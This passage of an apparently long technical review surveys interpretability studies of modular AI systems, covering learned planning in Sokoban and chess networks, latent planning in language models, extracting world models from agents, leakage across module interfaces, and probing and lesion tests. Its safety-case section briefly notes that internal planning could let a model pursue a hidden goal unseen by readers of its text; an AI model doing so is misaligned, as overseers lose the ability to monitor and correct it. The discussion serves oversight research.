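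Several interventions support this account. In one level, a path ran into a wall and the network backed up to try another way. When the researchers made the activity at the wall positive instead of negative, the network kept planning through the wall. In another level, which had two equally good routes, removing the weights between "box down" and "box right" left both routes active. The agent had trained on 10 × 10 boards and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, where activity faded before a path was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25.

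The network therefore meets the three conditions for a planner. It represents alternative routes, it has some prediction of where each push leads, and changing those representations changes what it does. But it does not compare routes by their predicted reward. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a shorter route earns more, but the path channels don't record length. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect first. When Taufeeque and colleagues set up a route of 13 steps and one of 7 so that each lacked only its last two squares, the network chose the longer one.

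They describe the DRC as a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned searcher that the commenter on LeCun's proposal had worried about. The label is reasonable if searching for a route to the targets counts as pursuing an objective, but less apt if an optimizer must score its options, because the DRC's choice depends partly on which route connects first. Either way, the commenter was right that training can produce a search in a module that nobody labelled a planner.

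Taufeeque and colleagues' account is incomplete. They could not interpret 21 of the channels and do not know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. They found similar path channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, but all had the same architecture. A DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, which makes it easy to learn to spread a path from square to square. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but it is still not known whether general-purpose agents learn to plan in less grid-like environments.

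### Look-ahead inside a chess policy network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose search resembles MuZero's but uses the actual rules of chess. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. In a diagram, the search would be labeled the planner and the part that suggests moves would be labeled the policy. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the search and studied the policy network alone. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

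The network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced one vector at a time with its value from a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece added, and measured how much this reduced the network's probability of playing the right move. To make such alterations easier, they used a version of the network that takes only the current position as input. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), also uses such a version.

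The most informative square was the one where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing its vector in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the present move's landing square, reduced them by only 0.55 on average. One attention head often carries information from the next move's landing square to the present move's. In over 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in that head to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5. A probe predicted the player's next move after the reply with 92% accuracy.

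A module named "policy" does some of the look-ahead that the diagram assigns to the search. This is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results, because the experiments followed the best line of play in puzzles the network solved and did not show that the network compared that line with others.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined what happens when this look-ahead fails to determine the move. They applied the network's output module to its intermediate layers to see which move it would produce from each. In 8,648 puzzles, some intermediate layer yielded the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. About 46% of these puzzles ended in checkmate. When the researchers repeated the earlier tests on them, they found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

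In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned bias towards safe play in the later layers. When they steered the network away from that bias, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously missed. Part of this gain may come from the choice of puzzles, since a push towards aggressive play would favour sacrifices even without look-ahead. Still, the network evidently had information about the winning line that it did not use to choose its move. Its value module gave a higher value to the position after the right move than to the position after the chosen move in 97.0% of the puzzles, so comparing those two positions would nearly always have corrected the mistake.

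### Words that language models choose in advance

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their diagrams show no module for planning what comes later. *Latent planning* is planning that a model does without writing it down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define it by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the representation must also cause it to choose earlier words that fit (backward planning).

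In their simplest test, a model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model that writes "an" must take account of a word it hasn't written yet. The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

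Hanna and Ameisen decomposed the models' activity into *features*, directions that each ideally stand for one concept, and found features for the coming word, such as "accountant". Setting these to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made them better. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common and so a good guess without planning. To check whether the "accountant" feature favoured "an" directly, like a fixed association between two words, the researchers froze the model's other features and repeated the intervention. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence passed through intermediate features, including ones for choosing the article.

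The models did less planning when they had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet. Editing the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme at the end of the second, which satisfies the first condition. But the words before the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the original words. Lindsey and colleagues had found in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does choose words that lead up to a planned rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found hints of this over short phrases in the larger models they tested.

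A model can meet both conditions with one intended word and no alternatives, which is less than a planner usually provides. The results also do not set an upper limit on planning in current systems, because the models studied are small by 2026 standards and planning increased with size.

### Recovering dynamics from Q-values

The studies so far looked for plans inside networks, but researchers can also recover a world model from an agent's outputs. Very different environments can produce the same ordinary value function, which is why value equivalence leaves so much of a dynamics model undetermined. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that this ambiguity can disappear if the agent has learned values for enough different goals.

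Suppose an agent has a Q-value for each state s, action a and goal g. By the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′|s, a)·[r(s′, g) + γ·V(s′, g)],

where the expression in brackets is the value of arriving in the next state s′ when the goal is g. Call it M(g, s′). Anyone who knows the agent's Q-values, its policy and the rewards can calculate every entry of M, because V(s′, g) is the average Q-value of the actions that the policy chooses in s′. The transition probabilities are then the only unknowns. For a given state and action, write them as a column P and write the Q-values for the different goals as a column Q. The equation becomes

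MP = Q.

This is a set of linear equations, with one equation for each goal and one unknown for each possible next state.

An agent is in a row of three rooms. Walking moves it one room, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and each step of delay halves the reward. Room 1 also has a lift that takes the agent to room 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaves it in room 1. An outsider wants to find p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probabilities that a ride ends in rooms 1, 2 and 3.

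If the goal is room 3, arriving in rooms 1, 2 and 3 is worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The agent's Q-value for the lift is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so the outsider knows that

0.25p₁ + 0.5p₂ + p₃ = 0.4.

The true probabilities (0.8, 0, 0.2) satisfy this equation. So do (0.4, 0.6, 0), which describe a lift that often goes to room 2 and never to room 3. One goal is not enough to tell them apart. If the agent has also learned values for reaching room 2 and room 1, there are two more equations:

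0.5p₁ + p₂ + 0.5p₃ = 0.5

p₁ + 0.5p₂ + 0.25p₃ = 0.85.

The only solution to all three is (0.8, 0, 0.2). (Since probabilities add up to one, the first two goals would actually have been enough here.)

Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment with random transitions, an outsider can recover the transition probabilities from Q-values for almost any choice of rewards if there are at least as many goals as states. If each action has only one possible result, a single goal usually suffices, because the outsider only has to find the next state whose value matches the Q-value. This can fail when two states have the same value, as rooms 1 and 3 do when room 2 is the goal (both are worth 0.5).

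For larger environments, the researchers use *P-learning*, which adjusts a candidate dynamics model until it agrees with the agent's fixed Q-values. They first tried it in FourRooms, a small grid world. One goal was enough to recover the dynamics almost perfectly when movement was deterministic. It took four goals when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could teleport.

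In Reacher, the two-jointed arm described earlier, the agent learned values for four fingertip positions. Its Q-values had a normalised error of 0.57, yet the extracted dynamics had an error of only 0.00012. Values can be wrong without changing the extracted dynamics. For example, if no reward is nearby and each action has one result, Q(s, a) = γ·V(s′) still holds for the same next state when all the values are halved. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies did nearly as well as possible on three new goals, including one that required a particular speed of rotation, although the original agent had trained only on positions.

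The researchers also trained two agents on MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. One agent had four goals defined by position, and the other had four defined by velocity. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers see this as a sign that agents with different goals can learn similar models. But both models deviated from the true dynamics in almost the same way, so some of the agreement may come from the extraction method.

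Among Reacher agents trained with networks of different widths and depths, those that earned more reward had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Larger networks might improve reward and model accuracy separately, so the correlation does not show that a more accurate model of the dynamics made the agents perform better.

### Recovering dynamics from choices

An outsider may not have access to Q-values. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the agent's choices alone can be enough, if it is competent at a wide enough range of goals. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

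- *Environment*: it has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- *Agent*: it observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input.
- *Goals*: each is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- *Competence*: for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

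Under these conditions, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent in the three rooms achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate of the lift's 0.2 chance of reaching room 3 would be off by at most 0.06. Longer goals reduce the error, even for an agent that often fails.

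The recovery method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues, without looking inside the agent or watching the lift. For example, the agent might have to ride the lift 100 times and choose between reaching room 3 at most k times and reaching it more than k times. If each option starts with a different action, the agent's first move shows its choice. A perfect agent would pursue "more than k" for values of k up to 19 and "at most k" from 20 upwards, so the switch at k = 20 implies a probability of about 0.2 of reaching room 3 on each ride.

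Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents concerned only with the next state, because such an agent can choose optimally for every goal of this kind while its choices reveal nothing definite about the transition probabilities. For more capable agents, they tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agents became able to handle longer sequences.

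The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If the lift had a 0.001 chance of reaching a fourth, dangerous room, the bound for the same agent would be about 0.005, nearly five times that probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem without its choices showing that the danger exists.

### From extractable to used

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, because learning a general agent's policy provides as much information as learning a world model. This claim about information does not imply that any part of the network represents the transition probabilities, or that the agent uses them when it acts. They acknowledge that the theorem proves a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

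An outsider can recover a world model from an agent that makes no predictions. Suppose a programmer uses a perfect simulator of the three rooms to calculate the best action for every goal and history, stores the answers in a table and deletes the simulator. An outsider could offer the table either-or goals and calculate the lift's probabilities from its many separate answers, exactly as with a planner. The outsider's calculation produces the model, since no entry in the table records where the lift goes and the agent only looks up actions.

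The same applies to Q-values. In Reacher, the extracted model supported goals based on speed, but the original agent did not pursue those goals. The researchers had to extract the model and train new policies in it. The result therefore gives only limited support to the hypothesis that value networks make up for poor dynamics models. It shows that value networks can contain the necessary information, but not that agents use it for that purpose.

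There is good reason to think real networks differ from the lookup table. Their capacity is limited, and storing separate answers for thousands of goals wastes it if one description of the environment would serve for all of them. Letcher and colleagues cite families of environments in which the transition rules need exponentially less machinery to compute than the optimal Q-values. Training may therefore favour a shared model once an agent has to handle many goals. How often this happens has to be measured empirically, and neither extraction method can measure it.

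Changing the environment could show whether the agent's values for all goals depend on one stored rule about the lift or are stored separately. Suppose someone repairs the lift so that it always reaches room 3, and the agent then practises only with room 3 as its goal. Its values for rooms 1 and 2 should also change if they depend on the shared rule, but stay the same if they are stored separately. A neural network could fall anywhere between these extremes.

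The Sokoban studies come closer to showing that the network uses its representation, because they changed the representation inside the network and observed a new route, then new behaviour. In the chess studies, changing representations of a later move affected the present one, but later layers could override the result. A world model extracted from a network's outputs has not passed either kind of test.

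### What a safety case must cover

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case that relies on overseers reading the planner's output assumes that planning happens only in the planner, so it needs evidence about the other modules too. In the systems above, researchers found planning or look-ahead in a recurrent memory and a policy network, neither of which had been explicitly trained to plan.

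The same problem arises with language agents, where an overseer may treat the written plan as the planner's output while the network that writes it also plans internally. Hanna and Ameisen point out that internal planning could let a model pursue a hidden goal without alerting anyone who reads its text. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models, which is mildly reassuring about those models but not about larger ones.

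Deleting an agent's dynamics model does not necessarily remove its information about the environment. A developer might delete the model to make the agent less able to exploit its environment. If the remaining policy is still competent at long sequences of goals, the theorem implies that the policy still contains accurate information about the environment's common transitions. The developer would have removed the part of the agent that was easiest to inspect and left the information in the policy, where it is harder to read.

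The module labelled "world model" needs similar care, because correcting its errors leaves the value and policy networks unchanged. An auditor could extract a second world model from the agent's Q-values and compare it with the labelled one. Disagreement would show that the value network and the labelled module embody different assumptions about the world. Agreement would be less informative, because the extracted model may miss rare dangers and the comparison would not show which model, if either, the agent uses to choose its actions.

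## Interfaces that carry more than their label says, or something else

The Sokoban and chess networks did some of their planning in modules with other names. Interfaces between modules can also carry information that their labels don't mention, which researchers call leakage. For example, a number labelled "probability that the goal is on the right" might always give the correct direction but also vary with the distance to the goal. Leakage differs from the reasoning shortcuts described earlier, in which the concepts themselves were wrong, because it can occur even when the labelled content is accurate.

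### Measuring a leak in bits

Let C be the labelled concept, Z the message that crosses the interface and Y the target that the later modules must predict. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(Z; Y | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, Z).

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The first term is the uncertainty about the target for someone who knows the true concept, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when that person also receives the message.

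Suppose all 20 situations in the five-cell corridor are equally likely, C is the direction of the goal, and Y is the number of steps to it. In either direction, the goal is one, two, three or four steps away with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so H(Y|C) is 1.85 bits. The encoder sends 0.9 if the goal is in the next cell to the right and 0.7 if it is farther right. It sends 0.1 if the goal is in the next cell to the left and 0.3 if it is farther left. Rounding the message to 0 or 1 always gives the correct direction.

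But the message also distinguishes goals in the next cell from more distant ones. If the goal is in the next cell, the distance is known. With probability 0.6 it is farther away, and the distance is two, three or four steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, an uncertainty of 1.46 bits. H(Y|C, Z) is therefore 0.6 × 1.46 = 0.88 bits, and the leakage is 1.85 − 0.88 = 0.97 bits. An encoder that used four different numbers on each side would leak all 1.85 bits.

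Training rewards sending extra information only if the labelled content is not enough for the task. If the agent only has to choose a direction, C already determines Y, so H(Y|C) is zero and a message can add nothing. If the agent must also predict value, which depends on the distance, the encoder can reduce the loss by sending the distance too, and a single continuous number has plenty of spare capacity for it.

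To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict Y from C and another to predict it from C and Z, then subtract the second classifier's average log loss from the first's. On artificial data with a known leak, the estimate generally fell as they reduced the leak. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true quantity of information, so small values should be treated with caution. The formula also does not count information in the message that is irrelevant to the target, such as the colour of the corridor wall.

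### Named steps in neural module networks

Neural module networks answer a question by turning it into a program whose steps are trained modules. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against an image, the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

A separate detector first draws boxes around objects in the image. The *find* module should estimate the probability that each box contains a dog, and *filter* should keep that probability high only for black dogs. The *count* module should turn each set of probabilities into a number, and *equal* should compare the two numbers. Training normally rewards only the final answer, even though the program reads like an explanation of how that answer was reached.

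Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, compared each module's output with what human annotators had marked as correct, using 536 examples from NLVR2 and 215 from DROP. The task in NLVR2 is to judge whether a sentence correctly describes two images, while DROP has questions about a passage of text that may require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The researchers supplied the correct programs for this test so that mistakes in translating a question into a program would not count against the modules.

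One image showed two dogs, only one of them black. A basic network correctly answered that "All the dogs are black" was false, but its *find* module had missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues explain that *find* was also doing the job of *filter*. But if *find* returned only the black dog, the program should have counted one dog and one black dog and answered "true", so the network must have reached the right answer some other way.

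The most flexible version of the *count* module receives visual features of the boxes, weighted by the probabilities from *find*, so it can detect dogs itself. In another example, *find* gave meaningless probabilities for most boxes, but *count* still returned the correct number, three.

Information also leaked into *find*. For the phrase "red car", *find* should receive only the word "car", but language encoders adjust each word's vector to its context, so the vector for "car" may also contain information about "red". *Find* could then learn to select only red cars, which would make *filter* redundant. One network failed to select any of the llamas in an image, presumably because the sentence also contained the word "eating" and none of the llamas were eating.

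Subramanian and colleagues tried two simpler counters. One just adds up the probabilities. The other, a graph-based counter with fewer than 300 parameters, also learns to ignore overlapping and improbable boxes. They also tried hiding the other words from the encoder, and pretraining *find* and *filter* on a different dataset with labelled boxes. They scored faithfulness, the match between module outputs and human annotations, with F1, which rewards a module for selecting the right boxes and avoiding wrong ones. The highest possible F1 was 0.89, because the detector did not propose a suitable box for every object.

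| Network on NLVR2 | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Counter with visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-based counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-based counter, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-based counter, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-based counter, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

A comparable network without modules scored 71.7%. The most faithful design was 2.5 points less accurate than the least faithful one, and its F1 was still only about half the maximum. Part of the remaining gap may come from objects that are rare or hard to mark with a box. The *find* module averaged 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins.

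On DROP, supervision improved faithfulness without reducing accuracy. The researchers used simple rules to work out which numbers and dates some modules should return, and trained the modules on these as well as on the answers. The error in the modules' outputs fell from 11.2 to 6.5, while the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing raised the error to 8.4. Without a sorting step, *find* has to pick out the longest touchdown itself when a question is about that touchdown, although its label implies that it returns all touchdowns.

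### Soft scores in concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder scores an image for human-readable concepts such as "black wings", and a predictor uses the scores to name the species of bird. People can correct a wrong score, which may change the answer. Training compares the scores with human labels and the final answer with the right one. The labels for the scores might seem to prevent leakage, since the basic neural module network had none for its intermediate steps.

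Early studies of concept bottleneck models found that a concept's score can carry information about more than that concept. In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a predictor can extract information about other concepts or the final answer from soft scores, such as a probability of 0.7. Even scores rounded to 0 or 1 leaked, though less. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues linked this leakage to concept sets that do not fully determine the answer, and proposed passing only rounded scores to the predictor. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

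*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) studies a small case with two concepts, where the answer is "yes" if either is present. Suppose each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. The answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the true value of the first concept provides 0.31 bits of information about it. An encoder could score the first concept 0.1 when neither is present, 0.4 when only the second is present, and 0.9 when the first is present. Rounding this score always gives the correct value for the first concept, but the unrounded score determines the answer and so provides all 0.81 bits.

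Their concepts-task leakage score is the extra information as a share of the answer's entropy, here (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62. The formula of Makonnen and colleagues would give zero if C included both concepts, because together they determine the answer. That formula therefore detects information missing from the whole set of concepts, while the leakage score detects information in the wrong place within the set.

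A model can have a large leak even when its accuracy is perfect. On images of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that both reached 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the final task. They then replaced each model's concept scores with the true concepts. One model performed as well as a predictor trained on the true concepts from the start, but the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. Its predictor had learned to rely on information in the concept scores that the true concepts did not contain.

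Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each part of the message to predict its concept but does not prevent that part from carrying other information. They add a penalty for any information about the image in each part that cannot be predicted from the true concept, including information irrelevant to the target.

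In one test, the model had to name an object's shape from concepts describing other properties of the scene. Horizontal position was not one of these concepts, and the researchers estimated what share of the total uncertainty about it the message removed.

| Model | Leaked information about position | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% |
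| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |

All four models predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy. The standard model therefore used information outside its concepts to get about three quarters of its answers right. Its message also carried some information about the vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task, so training does not reliably remove even useless information. On bird photographs, where the concepts described the species better, the strong penalty reduced accuracy only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

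A low leakage score can be misleading if the model does not use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concepts-task leakage score of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a whole vector. An energy-based model scored just 0.002, but little information leaked into its concepts because the model predicts the answer from the image instead.

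### Actions that contain the next frame

Robots can learn from recorded actions, but most video has no record of the actions that produced it. A latent action model is meant to fill this gap, and it has two parts. An inverse model takes two successive frames and returns a vector labelled "latent action". A forward model, a kind of dynamics model, takes the first frame and this vector and predicts the second frame. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the error in the predicted frame. Developers then use the latent actions in place of real action labels to train robot policies.

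The inverse model receives the frame that the forward model must predict. Suppose the agent in the corridor moves one cell left or right between frames, while a lamp's brightness rises or falls by 3 units at random. Each frame consists of two numbers, position and brightness, both models are linear, and the latent action is a single number. If the latent action encodes the movement, the forward model cannot predict the change in brightness, and its mean squared error is 9. If it encodes the change in brightness instead, only the movement is unpredictable, and the error is 1. Training therefore favours a latent action that contains no information about the agent's action.

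Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, prove a more general result for linear models. They divide each frame into a part the agent can control and an irrelevant part, such as the background. If the irrelevant part varies in every direction of the observation space, the latent action of every model that minimises prediction error depends on the irrelevant part of the next frame.

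The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best model had such a latent action. Its forward model could not predict random changes in the irrelevant part, so their variance would add to the error, including in the directions that the latent action can influence. One could then keep the same forward model and design an inverse model that supplies exactly the information missing in those directions. This would lower the error, so the original model was not the best.

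Lee and colleagues then looked for this leak in LAPA, an existing nonlinear model. They paired videos of a real robot with altered versions in which a simulated robot with a different body performed the same actions. They gave the inverse model a first frame of the original robot and a second frame of the altered one. They then gave the forward model the resulting latent action and the same first frame. If the latent action described only the movement, the prediction should have shown the original robot in its new position, but it resembled the altered robot's frame.

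They measured image similarity in decibels, where a fall of 10 means ten times the squared error. Similarity to the original robot's next frame was 7.3 decibels lower than for ordinary predictions of the original video, or about five times the squared error. Similarity to the altered robot's next frame was only 1.9 decibels lower than for ordinary predictions of the altered video. The model had never trained on a robot that changed body between frames, but unfamiliar input alone would not explain why it reproduced the altered robot so well.

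The researchers tested three remedies by training the model from scratch on the same kind of robot video:

- *Action labels*: the latent action must also predict the recorded action.
- *Crossed scenes*: the inverse model infers the latent action from one version of a scene, and the forward model uses it to predict the next frame of another version.
- *Stable features*: both models work with the output of DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder that is less sensitive to irrelevant changes, instead of raw pixels.

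The table shows the error in predicting the robot arm's movement from the latent action, scaled so that a model that always guesses the average has an error of 1. The last column repeats the test with the altered second frame. A positive number there means the prediction was closer to the altered robot's next frame than to the original robot's.

| Training method | Error in predicted movement | Similarity to altered minus original frame |
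|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.419 | +0.69 dB |
| Action labels | 0.120 | −3.95 dB |
| Crossed scenes | 0.359 | −3.18 dB |
| Stable features | 0.315 | −3.36 dB |

By this test, all three remedies stopped the model from copying the altered frame. They differed much more in how well the latent action predicted the arm's movement. The model trained with action labels did best, but it had trained on the quantity the test measured. Crossing the scenes removed most of the leak but reduced the prediction error only modestly, so a latent action that excludes irrelevant content may still be a poor record of the action. None of the models predicted the arm's rotation or grip better than guessing the average.

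In a separate simulation of a running cheetah with changing colours and camera angles, policies trained on the standard latent actions earned a normalised return of 0.05. The remedies raised this to between 0.15 and 0.18. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only linear models, so the argument for practical systems depends on these experiments.

### Why one remedy does not fit all three

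The three kinds of system leaked for different reasons:

| System | Spare bandwidth | Labels for the message in basic training | Access to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural module network | Visual features and context-dependent word vectors | None | No |
| Concept bottleneck | Continuous scores | Every concept | No |
| Latent action model | A code that can hold image details | None | The inverse model receives the next frame |

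Much of the unfaithfulness in neural module networks came from missing supervision. With the graph-based counter, pretraining on labelled boxes raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without loss of accuracy. More supervision helps less in concept bottlenecks because they are already trained on concept labels. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as they gave these labels more weight in training, but it never reached zero. The remaining problem is that the concept scores can carry more information than the labels. Rounding the scores or penalising the extra information can reduce this.

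Narrowing the interface can backfire in a latent action model. In the lamp example, a message of two numbers could carry both the movement and the change in brightness, but a message of one number loses the movement. The problem arises because the inverse model receives the frame that the forward model must predict. Crossing the scenes works by withholding that frame from the inverse model.

### When leakage is harmless

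Removing a leak can make a system worse for no benefit if only the final answer matters. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that people rarely know every concept a task requires, so a useful model often needs other information. On this account, a leak is benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack (*sufficiency*) and each concept's own information stays in a known part of the message that people can edit (*localization*).

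In one experiment, models had to identify bird species using 22 concepts. A model whose predictor received only the concept scores was 47.6% accurate. A second model, with 500 additional unlabelled numbers in its interface, was 73.3% accurate and predicted the concepts almost equally well. Correcting the second model's concept scores still improved its answers, but some other models with extra information in their interfaces barely responded to such corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga restored the response by also training them with the true concepts inserted, which taught the predictor to rely on the concept scores for the concepts and use other information only for the rest.

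This is a good defence of adding an unlabelled channel, but a weaker one of hiding information inside a labelled score. A diagram can show the 500 extra numbers, so readers can see that the concepts are not the whole explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga also reports that the five largest weights for each species were mostly the same in the two models, and takes this as a sign that the models used concepts in similar ways. But hundreds of smaller weights can together decide an answer, and the gap of 26 percentage points suggests that they often did.

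The two kinds of leak have different consequences when someone edits the message. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describe. If the model encodes this information in the score for grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly change the model's information about spread too. The correction would leave that information intact if it were in a separate channel.

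Leakage can also reduce accuracy when conditions change. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it may make corrections much less effective on unfamiliar data, and does not try to refute concerns that it encourages shortcuts. Subramanian and colleagues tested whether more faithful modules work better on new kinds of question, with mixed results. On DROP, they trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested them on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. On NLVR2, they tested longer programs and new combinations of modules, and the least faithful network tended to do best.

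## Tests of whether an interface means what its label says

An interface can carry the quantity its label names while the next module uses it for something else. Several tests can check for this, but they differ in strength. A probe shows only what can be decoded from the interface, whereas an interchange intervention shows whether later modules respond to a change in the labelled quantity as the label implies. A module that doesn't do its named job can still pass any one of these tests, so it helps to know how such a module would behave.

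### Probing with a control

A probe's high accuracy supports the claim that the encoder's output contains the probed quantity, but a powerful probe may have computed the quantity itself. A large enough probe could learn to report the agent's cell from the raw picture of the corridor, without an encoder.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe relies on memorisation. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the vector that ELMo, a language network, returns for each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control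 task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it could also memorise most of the random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. The random tags can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between their accuracy on real and random tags was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

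Selectivity can also be a misleading measure of a probe's power. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. It reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the control assumes the representation contains nothing that helps with random tags. If the representation makes each word easy to identify, the probe will do well on the control without being especially powerful.

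The control also has to match the shortcut a probe could use. In the corridor, an agent that walks towards the goal gets closer with every step, so a probe might estimate the distance from a step count in the agent's memory. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether inserting an internal vector from a written chain of reasoning into another run will succeed, and vectors from early in the chain succeed more often. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they had learned more than a vector's position in the chain.

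Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. A linear model could predict the strength of the motion from a single direction in each network's activity with an R² of 0.77, and the strength of the colour from another direction with an R² of 0.76. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percent. The networks did use information about motion, but it was spread over more dimensions, and they could perform the task without the most readable direction.

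### What a lesion can show

If performance falls after an ablation, the network needed something that passed through the ablated part, but the fall doesn't identify what that was. Suppose the corridor's "dynamics model" always returns the number 1. The last module subtracts the agent's cell from the goal's, multiplies the result by that number, and moves the agent right if the product is above zero. Ablating the dynamics model by setting its output to zero makes the agent go left everywhere, so it chooses correctly in only 10 of the 20 situations. The agent had relied on a constant, but someone might conclude from the fall that it had relied on predictions. Replacing the output with its average value instead of zero would reveal the mistake, because the agent would then walk as before.

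More selective damage seems more convincing. One patient with brain damage could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and another could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. These opposite deficits form a *double dissociation*. According to *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, researchers long considered it a gold standard for showing that two functions belong to separate modules.

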